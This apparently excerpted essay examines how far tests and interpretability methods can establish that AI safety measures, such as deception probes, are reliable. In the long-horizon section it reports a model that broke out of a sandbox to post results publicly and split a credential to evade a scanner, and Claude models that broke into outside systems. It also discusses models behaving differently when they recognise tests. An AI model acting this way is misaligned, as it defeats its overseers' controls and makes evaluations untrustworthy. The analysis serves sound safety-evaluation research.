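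A language model is easier to test than a flight computer in one respect, because a laboratory can run millions of prompts in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that very fast testing can measure tiny failure rates in systems that rarely receive inputs. But they point out that someone must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is the main obstacle for the deception probe, since the laboratory would need three million transcripts with labels it can trust.

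Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person with no prior opinion should believe. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, that person should think it will run for another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Anyone much more confident than that must have had good reasons before the test began. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the target is a median time to failure of a million hours, but testers can run the system for only a thousand. An observer who is convinced after the test that the system meets the target must essentially have believed so from the start.

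They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, perhaps worse than the one it removed. Only a long run without failures after the repair can restore confidence. The same applies when a developer updates a monitored model. The old trials still count only if there is some reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

A developer could reach a miss rate of one in a million by combining two probes that each miss one deceptive answer in 1,000, but only if their misses are unrelated. Suppose 1% of deceptive answers are hard to detect, each probe independently misses a tenth of the hard ones, and neither misses anything else. Each probe then misses one deceptive answer in 1,000, but both miss one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their misses were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini describe this pattern in programs that separate teams wrote for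 the same task. In experiments, combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team.

### Counting models instead of prompts

The laboratory wants to make the broader claim that its training recipe produces good probes on language models in general. Each model is one trial of that claim, however many prompts the laboratory runs on it. The 3,000 transcripts give a precise measure of how the recipe did on one model, much as the Comet's 18,000 test pressurisations measured the life of one cabin section.

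Suppose the recipe has worked on five models out of five. The formula with $n=5$ gives

$$1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45,$$

so the laboratory can't rule out that the recipe fails on up to 45% of models. It would need 59 successes in a row to bring the limit below 5%. Littlewood and Strigini studied the same question for methods of developing software. Starting from no prior opinion about the method, they found that after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts the expected chance of success on the next attempt is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For five models this is 6/7, which leaves one chance in seven that the recipe fails on the sixth.

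Even these figures hold only if the next model comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this was usually true of software. They asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building one that sends a pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically, and noted that no measure of similarity existed. The same problem applies to language models. Five models from one developer probably share much of their training data and design, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated models would.

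A larger model is also not a random draw from the models already tested, because the laboratory chose it for being larger than all of them. If the recipe fails only above some level of capability, it could succeed on 500 models below that level and fail on every model above it. How the results change with model size can therefore matter more than how many there are. If a probe's accuracy changes smoothly over a wide range of model sizes, a forecast for the next size has some support, although the trend could still change.

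### A bound for changed conditions

Learning theorists have studied what happens when a classifier meets data from a new source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on its error there. Let $h$ be a probe, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its error rate under test conditions $S$, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in use, under conditions $T$. Leaving out an allowance for estimating from a finite sample, the bound is

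$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The divergence $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference that any two probes of the same type can show between how often they disagree under $S$ and how often they disagree under $T$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single probe, $h^*$, can achieve under both conditions.

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. Whenever $h$ is wrong in use, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in use. That rate is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ higher than their rate of disagreement in the test. In the test, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

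Suppose the probe's test error is 0.1%, half the divergence is 10%, and $\lambda$ is 1%. The error in use could then be as high as 11.1%, almost all of it from the changed conditions. Another million test transcripts would barely lower this limit, because the test error is already the smallest term.

Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell test data from data collected in use. The easier the two are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from use, which developers lack for deception. The allowance for finite samples can also be very large. For a linear probe on 4,000 activations, with a million unlabelled transcripts from each setting, Ben-David and colleagues' formula gives an allowance of about 1.4 at 95% confidence. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound does not limit the error rate in that case.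 It is more useful for identifying what has to hold, which is that the two kinds of data are hard for probes of this type to distinguish and that some single probe works on both.

The bound also requires that the same probe can run under both sets of conditions. The small model's probe generally can't run on the larger model's activations, so the divergence in the formula isn't defined between the two models, and only the recipe for training the probe carries over.

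One way around this is to have the small model read the larger model's answers and run the original probe on the small model's activations. The bound then applies, but the probe no longer uses the activations of the model that might be deceiving people. To test a new probe on the larger model's activations, the laboratory would need labelled deceptive answers from that model.

### Forecasting from small samples

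An ordinary test records only whether each prompt produced a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability that each prompt would produce one. A prompt that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the worst we should expect among $n$ prompts. The forecast assumes that for large $n$

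$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the ten highest probabilities in the test sample. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, the factor is two thirds. The forecast is about one in 460 for 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for 100,000.

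Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but some forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

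These are good results for such small samples, but they depend on the assumed shape of the tail, and a sample of 900 may contain no sign of a different kind of failure. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. The forecasts extrapolate to more prompts from the same source on the same model. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of prompt changes, and they note that real attackers adapt to the model they attack.

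Researchers can also train a model to produce examples of the rare behaviour, then study those examples. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of doing this and finds that no earlier training method beats the simple baseline of collecting real examples by sampling from the original model, then training a copy of it on them. However, this baseline needs more sampling for rarer behaviours. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million answers.

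### New prompts and longer tasks

The effect of a new kind of prompt may be hard to see in an ordinary test. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment with Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect requests with harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that were absent from the training set. A linear probe on the model's activations scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.9% of the time.

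Probes built on sparse autoencoders coped worse with the change than ordinary probes. The team had expected them to cope better, since a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns. Probes that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. In a related comparison, linear probes trained on activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder scored only 0.002 lower than ordinary probes on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on shifted prompts. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have thought the two methods equally good.

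Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version, only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, and the linear probe's excellent result partly depends on that cleaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect similar flaws, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve performance.

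Linear probes don't always transfer this well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) trained probes to recognise whether a model could answer a question, then tested them on four other datasets. Ordinary probes did better than individual sparse autoencoder features on the training data, but results on the other datasets were mixed, and the ordinary probes varied widely. A developer therefore can't assume that either type of probe will work on new data.

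Longer tasks can also expose behaviour that does not appear in short tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one task, it was supposed to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results to a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

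In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

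That replay is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It doesn't give the number of sessions, so we can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this.

In 2026, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that recreates the situation with a hacking exercise that has no solution inside the permitted area.

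### Improvements with size

A method can also work better on larger models, as deception probes did in Boxo and colleagues' experiments. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the company's own models. Guide Labs labels its training data with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. It then trains a language model together with an added concept module, which splits the model's activations into these concepts, other concepts found during training, and a remainder.

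The company trained such models over a thousandfold range of computing power and measured four properties of the module. These included how accurately it detected the labelled concepts and how much of each prediction passed through concepts. Guide Labs fitted each measure $m$ to the formula

$$m(P,D)=e\pm\left(A_P P^{-\alpha}+A_D D^{-\beta}\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. All four measures improved with more computing power. A simpler version of the formula, fitted to much smaller models, came close for three measures on a model of 8 billion parameters, and the fourth turned out better than predicted.

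Guide Labs was reporting on its own product, and it measured a module explicitly trained for these properties, so the result gives little reason to think that ordinary models become easier to interpret as they grow. However, the design suits the question better than a count of successes, because Guide Labs used small models to make a numerical forecast and then checked it against a larger model. A laboratory could do the same with its deception probe by training probes on a series of models and predicting the miss rate for the next size up before measuring it.

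### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which may be false if it can recognise a test. Suppose a laboratory gives a model 3,000 prompts and sees no harmful answers, but the model recognises 90% of the prompts as tests and is more careful with them. Only the other 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no upper limit, however many prompts the laboratory adds.

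This can happen without any plan to deceive, if training rewarded cautious answers to prompts that look like safety tests. The laboratory can check how recognisable its tests are by training a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones, as it would to estimate the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. If a simple classifier succeeds, the model probably has enough information to succeed too. If the classifier fails, the result is only mildly reassuring, because the model may detect differences that the classifier missed. A larger model will probably be better at telling tests from real prompts, so a test that a small model couldn't recognise may stop working on its successor.

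Artificial tests can also make a probe look more reliable than it is. Suppose the deceptive transcripts all come from staged scenarios and the honest ones from ordinary conversations. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting that a scenario is staged, just as the probes for harmful intent could have relied on question marks. It might then miss real deception in an ordinary conversation. The laboratory can reduce this risk by staging honest scenarios too, so that staging no longer predicts the label.

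### Choosing the best of many methods

The zero-failure limit also assumes that the laboratory chose its probe before looking at the test results. Suppose it tries 100 probes, each bad enough to have only a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is $1-0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%, so a laboratory that reports only its best probe would very likely report a perfect score that was due to luck.

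There is a simple correction if the laboratory fixes the list of candidates in advance. It divides the 5% by the number of candidates, $c$, which changes the limit to

$$p\approx\frac{\ln(c/0.05)}{n}.$$

For 100 candidates and 3,000 transcripts, the limit rises modestly, from 0.1% to 0.25%. It rises further if the laboratory uses each result to design the next candidate. After 100 rounds of pass-or-fail feedback on the same transcripts, the search could have ended at any of $2^{100}$ probes, and a correction that covers them all gives a limit of 2.4%. The laboratory can avoid these corrections by testing the selected probe once on transcripts not used in the search.

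Automated researchers make this kind of search much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed training methods and data to reduce 10 alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's other abilities. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

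The comparison between the agents and the 28 human researchers was uneven. The agents could test and revise their methods, while each researcher had up to eight hours to design one method without that feedback. Part of the difference in results therefore reflects the agents' access to the scores. Selection may also have inflated the agents' scores on the benchmarks they were trying to improve on.

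The agents' best methods reduced failures on a benchmark held back from the agents and in simulated multi-turn conversations, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one used in the search. These results are good evidence that the methods' scores in the search were not just luck. But they cover only a few models, and they support another increase of similar size better than a jump to a model 100 times larger.

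Fresh tests protect against luck, but not against a method that exploits a flaw shared by the search benchmark and the fresh test. For instance, if both rely on the same mistaken idea of deception, a method could do well on both and leave real deception untouched. *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk on interpretability methods, recommends fixing the criteria for success in advance. This stops researchers from changing the criteria once they see the results, but they still have to choose good ones.

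The agents worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research tasks that have no clear measure of success and are hard for people to supervise. It argues that automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Testing on held-out data would not expose these errors, because nobody would know how to score the answers.

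## What interpretability methods cannot tell apart

Suppose one model is deceptive and another is honest, but an interpretability method gives the same output for both. The output can't help anyone decide which model they have, however well the method did in demonstrations. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $O$ is the output, then

$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid O)}{P(\text{honest}\mid O)}=\frac{P(O\mid\text{deceptive})}{P(O\mid\text{honest})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{honest})} .$$

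If both models produce $O$ equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. A thousand more demonstrations would not change them either, because $1^{1000} = 1$.

Researchers can look for pairs like this without a deceptive model by comparing a trained network with a copy that has random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so a method that describes what a network has learned should give a different output for it. Researchers call this kind of comparison a sanity check.

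### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's answer. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph looked convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produced maps that depended neither on the model nor on the data it had learned from. The paper likened these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in an image without a trained network.

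One of their checks randomised a network's weights layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results for a picture of a bird. Maps based on the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel, changed a great deal. Maps that multiplied the gradient by the pixel's own value became noisier, but the bird's outline stayed visible. The multiplication helps to explain this, because a black pixel has the value zero and so scores zero whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map even if the gradients are pure noise.

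In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that the network for handwritten digits did no better than chance, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for it. Only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. In some cases, a numerical comparison distinguished maps that looked alike, so part of the problem was judging them by eye.

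Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and drew the output as an image would pass the weight check, even though the image would explain nothing about the network.

### Attribution scores

Feature attribution methods score each input feature by how much it contributes to a model's output. Sanity checks test these methods one at a time, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a theorem about the whole family of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler functions, the method can score each function separately and add the results. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties.

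A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by income $x$, the baseline is $x=0$, and an applicant has $x=1$. Compare the models

$$f_0(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_1(x)=\begin{cases}4x & \text{if } x\le\tfrac12\\ 3-2x & \text{if } x>\tfrac12 .\end{cases}$$

$f_0$ and $f_1$ both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for this applicant, so every complete method gives income a score of 1 in both. But a small rise in income would help the applicant under $f_0$ and hurt them under $f_1$.

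The theorem extends this to models with many features, provided the class of models is rich enough, such as one that includes functions with many straight pieces. For any score and any local behaviour in one feature, the class contains a model that behaves that way near the input and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature that score. A test that uses only the score therefore can't identify the local behaviour better than random guessing.

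The guarantee of failure covers the worst pair of models in the class. It doesn't show that networks trained on real data often come in such pairs. It also doesn't apply to someone who runs the model again. Running it at an income of 1.1 answers the applicant's question, because $f_0$ gives 1.1 and $f_1$ gives 0.8.

Correlated features cause problems for interpretability methods even on very simple models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this for rankings of features by importance. Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One training run may produce a model that relies on the Celsius column, and another an equally good model that relies on the Fahrenheit column. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs, so it can't be stable unless it leaves the order of the two columns unspecified. The proof takes four lines and has been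 checked in Lean. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that scores for single features fail on simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it has a positive result for scores assigned to groups. In the example, temperature would get one score.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activations and how easily someone can describe their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these measures can distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of each model with random weights. As a control, they also replaced each input token's vector in the trained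 model with fresh noise, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

Another language model then read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. To score the description, Heap and colleagues highlighted words in new passages and asked the language model to judge from the description which highlights were correct. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control did little better than chance.

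On the smallest models, however, the random versions scored relatively low. Earlier work on single-layer transformers had also found that the scores separated trained models from random ones. A researcher who checked the measure only on small models could therefore have trusted it on larger ones, where it largely stopped working.

The features themselves help to explain the high scores. In an untrained model, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Features like these are easy to describe, and they are real, since even a random network passes on some information about which word it received. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely a feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while in random models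 it stayed low. They argue that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders have learned something from a trained model, but they don't claim that the autoencoders learn nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder. The partly randomised autoencoders scored close to normal ones on feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing a fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

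These comparisons make the sparse autoencoders look worse than they are, because the closest matches came mostly from a control that was only partly random. Each entry in that control's dictionary started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. A unit vector can meet this limit and still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

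With a completely random dictionary, one type of sparse autoencoder reconstructed 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the normal version. In another type, the editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. Reconstruction and editing scores therefore depend partly on what the dictionary has learned. Detecting a concept from a single feature is a much weaker test. A random dictionary sometimes matched the normal score exactly, because some of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

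### Several circuits in one network

A claim about a circuit can be ambiguous even if it passes every test of faithfulness. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible circuits and algorithms that fit the same small network. A made-up network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. It takes two bits, $a$ and $b$, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The units compute

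$$h_1=\max(0,a-b),\quad h_2=\max(0,b-a),\quad h_3=a+b,\quad h_4=\max(0,a+b-1),$$

and the network answers 1 if $h_1+h_2+h_3-2h_4$ is more than one half.

If we set $h_3$ and $h_4$ to zero, the remaining circuit gives the right answer on all four inputs by checking whether $a$ is on without $b$, or $b$ without $a$. If we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero instead, the remaining circuit is also right on every input, but it counts the bits and cancels the count when both are on. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, and each fails if we remove either of its units, yet they share no units and describe different algorithms.

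The deletion procedure that Hadad and colleagues analysed would return one or the other, depending on which unit it tried to delete first. Its guarantee would hold in both cases, because the guarantee never covered uniqueness. (Stronger methods for certifying circuits still allow several answers.)

### Mapping a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. For example, a language model should complete "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a pen to" with "Ann". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other person. If the network works this way, some part of its activations should hold that variable. Replacing that part with its value from a sentence in which the giver was named first should switch the answer to "Bob".

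The algorithm's variable may be spread over many activations, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that one block of numbers holds the variable. They swap that block between sentences, reverse the transformation, and run the rest of the network. The score is how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and every possible answer must be reachable from each layer. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in the right order, and the network must solve the task.

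The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activations, so the map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's variable, and produce new activations that lead to the required answer. The map may then be doing all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that maps like this can be learned even for networks that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned to complete sentences like the one about Ann and Bob. But flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. A perfect score for a trained model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model ran the algorithm.

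Restricting the map to a linear function, which can do little more than rotate the activations, removes most of this freedom. On the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. The restriction makes it possible for the test to fail, but it requires assuming that the network stores the variable linearly. If it doesn't, the test may miss an algorithm that the network does implement. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the assumption in this case, but say they can't justify it formally.

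Testing the map on new data also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly, as a lookup table would. But it had generalised well to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

The laboratory with the deception probe could use the same controls. It could train a second probe the same way, on the same 3,000 transcripts and the honest ones, but using a copy of its model with random weights. If the second probe did just as well, the original probe's score would not be evidence that it had detected anything the model learned about deception, because the wording of the transcripts would be enough to produce that score.

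### The difficulty of finding circuits

Even if a network has exactly one good circuit, finding it may take too long. A network with 100 components has about $10^{30}$ possible circuits, too many to try them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are intractable even for simple feed-forward networks. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't generally help. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that a version of the task is also hard to approximate.

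These are worst-case results, like the Klee–Minty examples for the simplex method. They show that any fast algorithm will fail on some networks, but not that trained language models are among those networks. Training might produce networks whose circuits are unusually easy to find, although nobody has proved that it does. Hardness means that researchers generally can't expect a fast method to guarantee that it has found the smallest circuit, but a circuit found by a quick heuristic can still be correct.

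Easier goals are sometimes tractable. Hadad and colleagues discuss what Adolfi and his co-authors call a quasi-minimal circuit, which must contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. Researchers can find one by listing the network's components in any order and imagining them deleted one at a time. The full network passes the faithfulness test and the empty one fails, so at least one deletion along the way must turn a pass into a failure. Researchers can find such a deletion by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million components. The resulting circuit may contain many components that do nothing useful, but researchers know at least one that it needs.

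### Using an explanation that isn't unique

An explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. In the network with four hidden units, either circuit correctly predicts the answer to every input. Someone who only wants those predictions can use whichever circuit is easier to understand.

Problems arise when the two circuits imply different results for an intervention. Suppose we found the circuit made of $h_1$ and $h_2$ and deleted it to stop the behaviour. The network would still produce the behaviour, using $h_3$ and $h_4$. From the circuit we found, we would also expect $h_4$ to be irrelevant, but setting only $h_4$ to zero makes the network give the wrong answer when both bits are 1. We can rely on an explanation to answer a question if every explanation that fits the evidence gives the same answer. Otherwise, we have to try the intervention on the full network.

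People can check many practical successes in this way. Potts (2025) points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and that causal abstraction has improved methods for steering language models. Researchers could measure whether the new classifier or the steering worked, so they did not need to know whether the explanation was unique.

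Potts, who is optimistic about the field, admits that he has no comparable success story for safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and no analysis of its internals is publicly known to have helped find or fix it. If he had to assess a model's risk, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working. By then, though, it will be harder to check an explanation against the model's behaviour, so it will matter more whether another explanation fits equally well.

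### When sparse features are unique

Some theorems give conditions under which only one explanation fits. For sparse autoencoders, that would mean that activations determine the features that produced them. Suppose a layer has two activations and three features, which point east, north and north-east. An activation vector that points north-east could come from the third feature alone or from the other two together. If we know that only one feature is active at a time, it must come from the third.

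The general condition uses the spark of a dictionary $A$, which is the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent. If at most $k$ features are active at once, *Position* (2025), a paper on making sparse autoencoders more consistent, gives the classical condition for a unique answer as

$$\text{spark}(A)>2k .$$

To see why, suppose two different combinations $z$ and $z'$ of at most $k$ features each give the same activations. Then $A(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ involves at most $2k$ features. Those features would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out. In the example, any two directions are independent but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the condition holds only for $k=1$.

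This argument assumes the dictionary is known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn it too. Learning it also requires data with sufficiently varied combinations of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the features are identifiable, even if their number is unknown, when few are active in each data point, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and there are at least as many data points as features.

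Those theorems show that the data determine the features, but not that training a sparse autoencoder will recover them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the training objective and finds that its best solution generally fails to recover the true features. It proves full recovery in an extreme case, where two or more features are almost never active at once and no two feature directions form an acute angle. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse autoencoders used 80 to 320 features at a time, which is far from that case.

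*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, two trained sparse autoencoders nearly agree on their dictionaries and on the features they use for each input. The conditions include a small reconstruction error and a least-squares fit for the strengths of the active features. Training results depend heavily on the random starting point, as Korznikov and colleagues note, so ordinary sparse autoencoders probably don't meet the conditions closely enough. Agreement also wouldn't show that the language model uses the features, because two sparse autoencoders trained on a random network could agree perfectly.

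Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data shows that sparse autoencoders can fail to learn the right answer even when it is unique. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features with random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so the spark (the size of the smallest dependent set) is 101, well above the 40 required for a unique answer. Yet when all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder found almost none of them, while explaining about 67% of the variance. The fourth type, which allows exactly 20 active features per input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, it found only 43%, and the other three found 7 to 9%. The features they found were almost all common ones, which is discouraging for detecting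 rare behaviours such as deception.

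## Circuits with proved properties

Researchers usually find a circuit by deleting components one at a time and checking on a sample of inputs that the output stays close to the original. The components may be neurons, the filters of an image classifier, or the connections between parts of a language model. Researchers delete a component by replacing its activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average.

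The result depends on the sampled inputs and the replacement values, and different choices might have exposed a bad circuit. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover small changes to the inputs or the replacement values, and those in *Certified Circuits* cover a few changes to the dataset.

### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier can't run a network on every input in a region, so it calculates limits on the activations instead. Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and

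$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2 .$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, which only shows that $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose because it ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be large. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the region at $x = 0$. When $x$ is positive, $h_2$ is zero, and when $x$ is negative, $h_1$ is zero, so $y$ is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property.

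A better calculation uses sloping lines as limits, which avoids the split. On this region $h_1\le(1+x)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-x)/2$, and adding them gives $y\le1$. The leading verifiers combine such limits with splitting. But each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. A verifier may therefore run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

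### Checking a circuit against its network

Input-robustness requires a circuit to stay close to the full network on every input near some chosen images, but verifiers normally examine only one network. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine a copy of the circuit and the full network into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier then has to prove that the two scores for the correct label never differ by more than the tolerance $\delta$.

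The joined network's shared input is essential because it lets the verifier track how both scores depend on the same pixels. Suppose the network's score and the circuit's score both range from 3 to 9 over the region. If the verifier found these limits separately, it would have to allow for a difference of 6, even if the two scores were equal on every input.

The replacement values get similar treatment. A circuit $C$ of a network $G$ is patching-robust if, for each chosen image $x_j$,

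$$\|f_C(x_j\mid\overline C=\alpha)-f_G(x_j)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\alpha\in\mathcal H_{\overline C}(\mathcal Z).$$

Here $\mathcal H_{\overline C}(\mathcal Z)$ is the set of activations that the components outside the circuit can take when the full network processes an input from the region $\mathcal Z$. The verifier again examines a pair, but with separate inputs. The full network receives any image in $\mathcal Z$, and the program copies its activations outside the circuit into the circuit's run on $x_j$. Researchers then don't have to choose between zero and an average, because the proof covers a range of values that the network can produce.

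### How often ordinary circuits fail

Hadad and colleagues compared ordinary and proved circuits on four small image networks. They found at least 100 circuits of each kind per network, each based on three images, and then used the verifier to check whether the ordinary circuits were input-robust around those images.

| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size: ordinary, proved | Average seconds: ordinary, proved |
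|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23, 2,971 |
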